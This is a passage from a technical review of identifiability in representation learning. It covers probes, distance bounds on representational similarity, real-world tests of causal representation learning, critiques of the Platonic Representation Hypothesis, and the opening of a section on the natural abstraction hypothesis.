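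A probe can also succeed when the representation is far from a linear function of the factors. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from enough random nonlinear features. They simulated this by passing two factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network. When the network's weights were random and untrained, a probe recovered the factors almost perfectly once the network had about 100 output features.

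They therefore also test the reverse direction by measuring how much of the representation's variance a linear function of the factors explains. The table gives approximate $R^2$ values for networks with 1,024 features. Weight decay penalizes large weights.

| Network | Factors predicted from representation | Representation predicted from factors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
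| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied this test and two related ones to six pretrained vision networks, using generated scenes with known layouts. The vision networks had more linear structure than random features but far less than the trained networks in the simulation.

A representation can contain a factor and still score low in the reverse test. Let $s$ be uniform with unit variance, and compare the representations $(s,\ s^2 - 1)$ and $(s,\ 10(s^2 - 1))$. A probe recovers $s$ perfectly from both. In the reverse direction, $s$ explains 56% of the variance of the first but only about 1% of the second. An invertible linear map relates the two, so they could belong to models with identical predictions. The reverse test therefore depends on the relative sizes of the coordinates, which linear identifiability does not determine and which training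 choices such as weight decay can change.

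## Do the guarantees survive imperfect training, finite data and real systems?

Two separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem that relates their last layers by a linear map doesn't strictly apply to any real pair. A useful guarantee would have to cover nearly equal predictions, and identifiability alone doesn't, because two very similar distributions may still correspond to very different representations.

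### Nearly equal predictions

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the KL divergence between their distributions is small. KL divergence is a natural measure to try because minimizing cross-entropy also minimizes the KL divergence from the true probabilities.

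Here is a small version of their construction. Two models classify photographs into four classes, using the directions below.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Model 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

Each photograph's representation is the direction of its class, and each label vector $w(y)$ is $\rho$ times that direction. For a cat, the scores for cat, dog, horse and ship are $(\rho, 0, -\rho, 0)$ in the first model and $(\rho, -\rho, 0, 0)$ in the second. If $\rho = 10$, both models give "cat" a probability of 99.99%. They differ only in whether a dog or a horse is the more likely mistake, and this difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence because both probabilities are tiny. The divergence is 0.13 for $\rho = 3$ and 0.0005 for $\rho = 10$.

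The representations don't depend on $\rho$ and never become linearly related. In the first model, the representations of cats and horses point in opposite directions. A linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs. As $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001. They also proved that if every training input has a single label, two classifiers can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero even if their representations are not linearly related.

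Something similar happened with ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. These runs illustrate the rearrangement, but their KL divergence of about 1.1 is too large to illustrate the theorem. Rearrangements may also be more common here than in ordinary networks, because two dimensions leave little room for ten classes.

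Comparing log probabilities fixes this, because unlikely labels then count too. The 2025 paper rescales the log probabilities, takes the difference between the two models, and defines their distance as the largest variation in that difference across inputs or labels. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is their dimension and a dissimilarity of 1 means no linear relation. For $M = 2$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. The two CIFAR-10 models had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs, wider networks learned closer distributions by this measure and more similar representations.

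A simpler distance appears in the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Let $u(x)$ list a model's scores for all labels, called logits, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance is

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2,$$

and the average canonical correlation between the representations is at least

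$$1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the $M$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's scores. In the four-class example, $d^2 = 2\rho^2$ and $\mu = \rho^2$, so the bound is zero for every $\rho$. Increasing $\rho$ makes the KL divergence vanish but doesn't produce a false guarantee of similarity.

A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some $\tau < 1/3$:

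$$d^2 \leq \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. This makes the guarantee useless for language models in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the two distances on distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions. The table compares students that minimized the KL divergence with students that minimized the squared logit distance.

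| Data | Student minimized | Accuracy | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| | Logit distance | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

A third test used generated images of birds with labelled attributes, such as crest colour, which the teacher's representation encoded linearly. Linear classifiers predicting these attributes from the KL-trained students' representations were barely more accurate than guessing (3%), although these students classified the birds well. For students trained on the absolute differences between logits, the linear classifiers' accuracy was within 17 percentage points of that for the teacher.

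The choice of distance may not explain the whole gap. On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence, so their objective may also have been easier to optimize.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, derives a more favourable bound for language models, but for a coarser object, the subspace a model uses for its predictions. Under its conditions, a model's excess prediction loss is at least $c\,\delta^2$, where $\delta$ measures how far this subspace is from the correct one. With $c = 0.01$, an excess loss of 0.0001 limits $\delta$ to 0.1. This is consistent with the four-class example, where both models use the whole plane and differ in how they arrange the classes within it.

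### Earlier layers

The bounds on KL and logit distance apply to a network's last layer, which determines the scores linearly. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. They split a network into an encoder $r$ and the remaining layers $g$, so its output is $g(r(x))$, and assume training always leads to the same outputs.

If $g$ preserves small distances exactly, the two representations can differ only by a rigid transformation (a rotation or reflection and a shift), as with the rolled-up sheet of paper. If $g$ instead multiplies small distances by at most $1 + L$ and at least $1/(1+L)$, going forward through one network's $g$ and back through the other's can multiply them by up to $(1+L)^2 = 1 + 2L + L^2$. The theorem states that the representations agree up to a rigid transformation and an error of at most

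$$\varepsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model.

The square root makes the bound grow quickly, to 0.14 at $L = 0.01$ and 0.46 at $L = 0.1$. A geometric example gives some intuition. If a point lies halfway between two others that are 1 unit apart, moving it sideways by 0.07 changes its distance to each by only 1%, so small errors in distance allow much larger errors in position.

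The theorem still assumes unlimited data and the lowest possible loss, so this error does not come from imperfect training. Nelson and colleagues leave finite samples and imperfect optimization to future work.

They also say that $L$ is hard to measure in real networks, so they first trained pairs of small autoencoders where they could control it. These are like VAEs but add no noise to the code. Each decoder had three layers with orthogonal weights and an activation function that multiplies negative values by $\alpha$, so $1 + L$ is at most $1/\alpha^3$. The square root is then at most 0.94 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and at most 7.9 for $\alpha = 0.5$. On images of handwritten digits, pairs with a smaller $L$ agreed more closely, as the theorem predicts.

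The next comparison used published models, each trained twice with the same architecture and data. The table gives the average mismatch after alignment, as a share of the representation's diameter. For the ICA column, ICA processed each representation separately, so alignment only had to match the order and signs of the coordinates.

| Pair of models | Reordering only | ICA, then reordering | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
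|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Unlike ICA, the rigid maps were fitted to pairs of matching representations, and they could also rescale the whole representation. ICA achieved 25% of the rigid map's improvement for Pythia, 40% for ResNet-18 and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. ICA therefore removes part of the rotation between two networks without comparing them, but a considerable mismatch remains even after the best linear map.

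So far, the guarantee is only that networks agree with each other. To show that they recover the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the true mixing function nearly preserves distances, and that reconstruction is perfect. Images of a white square moving sideways meet the distance assumption because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

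In tests on four image datasets with known factors, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average modularity score, which measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor, from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE averaged 0.59. On the only dataset of real photographs, which show a robot arm, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, while the β-TCVAE scored 0.51. The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings, so these scores show the best each method can achieve rather than what a user without labels would get.

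### Finite data in linear models

Even a perfect optimizer has only finite data to fit. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove finite-sample guarantees for causal representation learning in a restricted class of models. The latent variables $Z$ depend linearly on one another, and the measurements are $X = BZ$, without measurement noise. The noise terms in the causal equations needn't be Gaussian. In each environment, an intervention fixes an unknown group of latent variables at a constant value.

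The main requirement is that for any two variables, one environment fixes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Four environments are enough for six variables if the experimenter fixes each variable in a different pair of environments. Five are enough for ten variables and thirteen for a thousand, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically. Intervening on one variable at a time would require a number of environments proportional to the number of variables. Logarithmic growth is the slowest possible, even for someone who observes the variables directly and knows which ones each intervention targets.

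The case with six variables shows how the groups reveal individual variables. Suppose environments 1 and 2 fix the first variable. Because no two variables share the same pair, every other variable is constant in environment 3 or environment 4, and so causes no variation in the measurements there. The first variable's column of $B$ is therefore the only direction in which the measurements vary in both environments 3 and 4. A learner who doesn't know the targets can search for combinations of environments that share exactly one direction of variation.

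This step relies on noiseless mixing, since measurement noise would make the data vary in every direction. The theorem also requires two datasets without these interventions, and the variance of each variable's noise term must change by a different ratio between them. Lee and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the estimates of the graph, the latent variables, $B$ and the targets converge to the truth.

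They know of only one earlier error bound for causal representation learning. It covers the same kind of linear mixing with interventions on single variables, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples. At that rate, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. Neither guarantee covers the nonlinear mixing assumed in most work on images.

### Mixing functions that almost fit

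Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, find that some exact identifiability guarantees no longer hold when an assumption about the mixing function is slightly wrong. For example, if the mixing function is piecewise linear, Gaussian factors can be identified up to a linear map, which rules out an exact swirl. But a piecewise linear function can approximate a swirl as closely as one likes, and the resulting data are almost exactly Gaussian, just as if no mixing had taken place. The two cases are still distinguishable in theory, but telling them apart in practice may take an enormous sample.

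They demonstrated this by generating data with such an approximate swirl and starting a VAE at the true solution. Training moved it from there to a simple orthogonal transformation of the data, because the difference in fit was too small to outweigh the VAE's bias toward simple functions.

The same problem affects polynomials and any other class of mixing functions that can approximate every continuous invertible function, because every false solution is close to some function in the class.

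Local isometries, which preserve small distances, are more robust. A strong swirl shears the space, so no local isometry approximates it well. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure how far the derivatives of the mixing function and its inverse are from the nearest rotation, and average this over the factors' range. If the average is small, the factors are identifiable up to a linear map and a small error. The proof uses rigidity theorems from materials science, which imply that if a body is hardly stretched anywhere, its deformation is close to a rotation and a shift.

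The remaining mixture has the form

$$x = As + h(s),$$

where $h$ is a small nonlinear disturbance. For independent, non-Gaussian factors, they prove that one can still recover $A$ and the individual factors approximately. These results cover errors in the mixing function only, not dependent factors or finite samples.

### A test with light

Tests of causal representation learning have mostly used artificial data that satisfy the method's own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel introduced earlier by Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann. It contains a lamp, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. The five hidden factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarizers. The experimenters set these factors, so they know the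 true values and choose how the factors depend on one another. The experiment therefore tests the mixing, meaning how the factors produce the measurements, but not whether natural causes follow the assumed equations.

They repeated every test with a noiseless simulator in place of the tunnel. If a method works with the simulator but not with the tunnel, the real mixing probably violates one of the method's assumptions. If it fails with both, something else must be wrong too, such as the optimization or the amount of data.

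| Method | Simulator | Real tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, with an intervention on each factor | MCC 0.89 | MCC 0.29 |
| Multi-view method of Yao and colleagues | Colours recovered, angles not | Colours recovered, angles not |
| CITRIS, which uses time series with known intervention targets | $R^2$ 0.12 | $R^2$ 0.09 |

The contrastive method received 60,000 images. With the real images, it returned very different causal graphs from each of five random starts. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise, which the method's implementation assumes is absent. In the tunnel, the noise isn't simply added to the image, and they suggest that it makes interventions harder to detect. If so, the method failed because a false assumption led to a statistical problem, and the failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

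The multi-view method failed in a different way. It did not recover the polarizer angles, even though it compared the images with sensors that measure those angles almost directly. The light that reaches the camera depends mainly on the difference between the two angles. For example, settings of 10° and 40° dim the light as much as 40° and 70°, and only reflections at the edge of the image distinguish the two pairs. A supervised network with the same architecture could still read both angles from the images, which suggests that the problem was estimation rather than identifiability. The method did recover the colours, using sensors that violate one of its assumptions.

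CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, for reasons that remain unclear. Gamella and colleagues left out an extra criterion that CITRIS's developers had used to choose among trained models, because applying it requires knowing the true factors. They reproduced the original papers' synthetic experiments and searched widely over training settings, but can't rule out that other architectures or more data would help.

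The paper was revised after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues. The revision corrects a statement about the $R^2$ score used for the multi-view method and clarifies that different settings of the tunnel do produce different images. It still reports that all three methods failed to recover the factors consistently.

*CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated scenes, both static and moving, with known causal variables. Its images are more complex but lack the physical noise that made the contrastive method fail. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the light-tunnel data to predict how the red light affects a sensor, a task that doesn't require a learner to recover hidden factors.

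### A test with cells

Biological data rarely come with known factors, so researchers have to test whether a representation is useful. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Technical differences between experiments, called batch effects, can hide how disabling a gene changes the images. The researchers trained classifiers to tell altered cells from unaltered ones and tested them on plates kept out of training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for four of the six genes tested, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

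| Gene altered | Original | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA improved on whitening for all six genes, by 0.004 to 0.025. The random rotation is a useful control because it retains the same information. The classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes affects them. The most useful quarter of the coordinates also held more of the biological signal, relative to the rest, after ICA than after whitening alone.

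The gains are evidence that ICA's axes separate biological from technical variation better than arbitrary axes do. But they are small, and much of the improvement came from whitening, which doesn't identify individual factors. A coordinate could also help predict a gene's effect even if it combines several cellular processes.

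## Does measured similarity show that networks found the same factors?

Theorems about agreement rest on conditions that real networks rarely meet, but anyone can measure how similar two trained networks' representations are. The best-known claim based on such measurements comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, even when one learns from images and another from text, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". In their analogy to Plato's cave, pictures and sentences are shadows of one underlying world. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of identifiability theory, with one set of latent variables and a separate mixing function for each kind of data.

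### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

An image network and a language model share neither inputs nor coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compare them through 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they find the ten other images with the closest representations in the vision model. They do the same for its caption in the language model and count how many image–caption pairs appear on both lists. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two lists for pair $i$, the score is

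$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)\rvert}{k}, \qquad k = 10.$$

Two unrelated representations would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more alike. But the overlap between vision and language only reached 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. Some of the gap probably comes from details missing from the captions, since more detailed captions raised the overlap.

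"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks' representations become more similar. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks are also biased towards simple solutions, so they tend to find the simpler ones among those that fit equally well.

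Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized world of discrete events, where each event produces exactly one image and one caption. A contrastive learner treats observations that occurred close together in time as positive pairs. With enough capacity and data, its representation $r$ satisfies

$$r(x_a)^\top r(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + \text{constant}.$$

If two events occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm of that ratio is 1.39 for both their images and their captions. The two learners therefore end up with the same table of dot products, apart from a constant. If the constants are also equal, their representations differ only by a rotation or reflection, so even in this ideal case nothing determines the individual coordinates.

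In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) doubt that this explains real networks. Images and texts may have different co-occurrence statistics, and most language models aren't trained contrastively. Representations with a few thousand dimensions also can't reproduce an arbitrary table for billions of observations, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that the real table is simple enough to reproduce. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the claim itself, because Huh and colleagues define the underlying reality as a sequence of events. A sequence of events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

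### What similarity scores ignore

Every similarity measure treats some pairs of different representations as identical. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, takes each network's table of dot products between inputs, centres it, and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert},$$

where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the centred tables. Rotating a representation doesn't change its dot products, so it doesn't change the CKA either.

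| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | The best-correlated weighted sums of coordinates | Any invertible linear map | Nonlinear distortion, missing factors |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale | Also unequal stretching |
| Procrustes distance, after centring and scaling | Positions after the best rotation | The same as CKA | The same as CKA |
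| Representational similarity analysis, with distances | Distances between inputs | At least the same as CKA | Changes in relative distances |
| Neighbour overlap | Each input's $k$ closest inputs | Anything that leaves these sets alone | Any change in who is near whom |
| MCC | Coordinates, matched one-to-one | Order, sign and scale of each coordinate | Also rotation |

(For the Procrustes distance, "lower" means less similar, so a larger distance.) Of these measures, only the MCC can give a low score to two representations that differ only by a rotation, which is the difference that matters for whether a network has separated the factors.

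Suppose four photographs differ in an object's position and hue, with (position, hue) values of $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,2)$. Model A returns both numbers for each photograph. Model B rotates them by 45°, so each of its coordinates combines position and hue. Model C returns position and hue separately but triples the position.

| Compared with model A | Canonical correlation | CKA | Overlap of nearest neighbour | MCC |
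|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (factors mixed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Model C (factors separate) | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |

Model B mixes the factors but is identical to model A as measured by CKA and neighbour overlap. Model C separates the factors perfectly but shares no nearest neighbour with model A, because it triples the position, so each photograph's nearest neighbour is one with the same position. So neither a high score nor a low one shows whether two networks have separated the same factors.

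*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a philosophical argument. If a network's state varies with several correlated things, measuring covariation can't determine which of them the state represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can also score higher without being more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, one of which is width. With a limited number of inputs, wide representations have a positive CKA even if they are unrelated. For example, if both representations spread their variance evenly over 256 directions, CKA still averages 0.25 after shuffling the pairing of 1,024 inputs. Neighbour overlap averages 0.01 after shuffling, whatever the width.

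The other reason is depth. Nobody knows which layers should match, so researchers compare every pair of layers across the two networks and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Because the scores are noisy, the best one tends to rise with the number of comparisons.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives the distribution of scores that chance would produce. They take its 95th percentile, $\tau$, as the new zero:

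$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with $\tau = 0.25$ becomes 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same captioned images that Huh and colleagues used. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
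| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances also showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because two networks with the same global geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but networks with the same neighbourhoods can still have different global geometries.

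Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace part of this result to the correction. The layers with the highest chance level set the threshold $\tau$, even if other layers produced the best raw score, and the chance level grows with width. Across three sizes of LLaMA-1, calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Across the Pythia models, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

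Their results also weaken the case for neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in the representations before normalizing them. With normalization alone, the trend at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. These correlations come from a handful of model sizes, so the exact values mean little. But because the trend's direction depends on a preprocessing step, it is poor evidence that the representations are converging.

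Measured similarity also depends on the number of test images. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. In a larger collection, an image's ten nearest neighbours resemble it more closely, so the test requires finer distinctions. The overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed barely fell. Koepke and colleagues had concluded from a similar drop that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to the change of scale, since the overlap stays nearly constant when the number of neighbours grows with the collection. Both could be right, because the models may agree that a photograph of a dog resembles other photographs of dogs but disagree about which ones it resembles most.

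### Neighbours, trees and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on their size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by using a measure that is global but ignores the size of distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

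They then add distances gradually. Each shared neighbour or link gets the weight

$$e^{-\lvert \log d_A - \log d_B\rvert/\tau},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its normalized lengths in the two networks and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.39 for $\tau = 0.1$.

On the same 204 pairs of models, with Gröger and colleagues' calibration, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. Adding distances reduced both by similar amounts:

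| Tolerance $\tau$ | Share of neighbour overlap left | Share of tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a stricter tolerance lowers the weight of every mismatch. The trend with model size also flattened, which is stronger evidence. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

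However, the tree captures less global structure than it appears to, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in almost all pairs of models, but no trend with size was established. So the global half of You and colleagues' conclusion mostly repeats the local half.

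Shi and colleagues explain the disagreement between these studies by ranking the criteria by strength. If all distances match between two networks, the order of the distances must match too, and therefore so must the neighbours and spanning trees. Matching neighbours don't imply matching trees, or the reverse. The idealized proof by Huh and colleagues is about all distances, but their evidence comes from neighbours, one of the weaker criteria. Even the strongest criterion compares only distances, so model B above would satisfy them all. These studies also rely largely on the same few families of language models, none released after 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

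### Shared features

Bangachev and colleagues come closer to comparing individual factors. They suggest that networks agree because each input has a few attributes, such as "dog" or "outdoors", and every network represents an input as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes. The attributes are the same for all networks, but the directions and weights differ.

To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from vision, language and combined models. For most pairs of representations, especially those pairing images with text, neighbour overlap was higher between the sparse features than between the original representations. They then matched the features of two networks one-to-one. The correlation between matched features exceeded the value for shuffled inputs by thousands of standard deviations.

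Unlike CKA, this matching can detect a rotation of the features. But the number of standard deviations shows only that the match isn't due to chance, not that it is close. The axes also come from the sparse autoencoder, whose training favors directions that are rarely active. If the factors behind the images aren't sparse, two networks could yield matching features that each combine several factors.

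Some of the disagreement between networks looks like ordinary estimation error. Language models and text-embedding models agreed less on rare English words, and the drop in agreement was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The error in an average likewise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The pattern persisted when Bangachev and colleagues compared only words that the models process as a single token, or only words of one type, such as nouns.

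### Why would networks agree at all?

Reizinger and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that identifiability can produce the convergence Huh and colleagues describe. If each network recovers the factors up to a linear map, the networks' representations must also match each other up to a linear map. Many training methods amount to minimizing cross-entropy, for which linear identifiability holds under the conditions described earlier, so representations could match even when the training objectives look different.

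The same paper lists what this theory leaves unexplained. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it doesn't account for batch size, initialization or training that stalls before the optimum. It also doesn't explain why networks lose some factors completely, why a layer before the last one often works better on new tasks, or why networks trained without labels are often, but not always, similar.

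Linear identifiability predicts a high canonical correlation, but not a high CKA or neighbour overlap. Models A and C, for example, differ only by a linear map but share no nearest neighbours. Explaining why networks share neighbours therefore also requires some limit on how much each network stretches its representation.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, find such a limit in the training procedure. They study deep linear networks that multiply the input by a fixed invertible matrix, then by a series of trainable matrices $W_1, \dots, W_D$, then by another fixed invertible matrix. Two networks of different widths and depths learn the same noisy linear targets, but each network's inputs are transformed by a different invertible matrix.

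Most perfect solutions don't agree. Multiply one layer by any invertible matrix $T^{-1}$ and the next layer by $T$, and the output stays the same while the representation between them changes. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights in finite steps on small random batches, behaves approximately as if it minimized

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2,$$

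where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ the step size. This hidden preference for small gradients is called implicit regularization. Ziyin and Chuang prove that among all perfect solutions, those with the smallest gradients have the same representation in every layer of both networks, up to rotation and scale.

A small case shows how this works. Let a two-layer network reproduce two independent factors of unit variance from targets with equal, independent noise. The first layer multiplies the factors by $a$ and $b$, and the second divides by them again. The loss doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$, but the penalty is proportional to

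$$a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2} + b^2 + \frac{1}{b^2}.$$

The penalty is lowest when $a$ and $b$ are 1 or −1. Tripling the first factor, as model C does, raises that factor's contribution to the penalty from 2 to 9.1. If the first layer instead rotates the factors and the second rotates them back, the penalty stays at its minimum, so it doesn't push SGD toward model A rather than model B.

Networks can even agree perfectly while all missing the same factor. The theorem covers networks that are only just wide enough for their targets. If the targets depend on only one of two factors, such a network can represent only that factor. Every wider network has to agree with it, so they all discard the other factor.

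The proof requires noise in the targets that is independent of the inputs. It also concerns the minima of an approximate objective and doesn't show that SGD reaches them. Bangachev and colleagues consider the model too simple, because a network with the same representation in every layer gains nothing from its depth.

### Telling the explanations apart

Identifiability and implicit regularization can both contribute to the similarity between networks, because they explain different kinds of agreement. If the data determine a representation up to a linear map, changing the optimizer shouldn't affect canonical correlations between networks that reach the best loss. It could still change the distances between inputs in each network's representation, and therefore CKA and neighbour overlap.

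Shi and colleagues tested this in linear autoencoders, where the decoder can undo any invertible change to the encoder. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each dataset size agreed on distances or neighbours within the chosen tolerance. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. Under every training procedure, pairs trained on at least that many examples reliably matched up to an invertible linear map. In these models, the data determine the representation up to a linear map, and the training procedure selects one version of it. The results were less clear for image classifiers. Without weight decay, neighbours in a nine-dimensional layer agreed in all 96 pairs of runs on 250,000 images, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they wouldn't agree reliably.

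None of these studies ran the same comparison on large vision and language models. That would require training networks on the same data to the same loss with different step sizes, batch sizes and weight decay. Reducing the number of labels would also be informative, because with few labels, linear identifiability leaves the extra dimensions of a representation free to differ between networks. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, SGD removes those dimensions, so the networks would still agree.

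To test whether networks found the same factors, researchers would also need data whose factors they know, such as generated scenes with captions that state every factor. They could train vision and language models separately, then compute the MCC between each model's representations and the true factors on test scenes where the factors vary independently. If training determines distances but not axes, CKA between runs would be high while the MCC varied from run to run.

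## Do identifiability theorems support the claim that learners share abstractions?

The researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which many different kinds of minds will form much the same high-level concepts if they live in the same world. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three claims. For most physical systems, a summary with few dimensions contains the information that matters far away. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. And a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries. Identifiability theory bears mainly on the last claim, and the argument from it has four premises:

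1. The learners predict the same observations.
2. They use the same class of model, with the same number of latent variables.
3. The data vary enough to satisfy a theorem's diversity condition.
4. Whatever the theorem leaves undetermined is too small to turn one concept into another.

If the learners, Alice and Bob, meet a theorem's conditions on predictions, models and data, then there is a map from Alice's latent variables to Bob's. By the last premise, we can call variables related by such a map the same concept.

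The argument is valid, and it doesn't require the model to be true, since learners that share a wrong model can still agree. When a premise fails, the learners may still agree, because most of the theorems give only sufficient conditions, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect agreement.

### The same predictions

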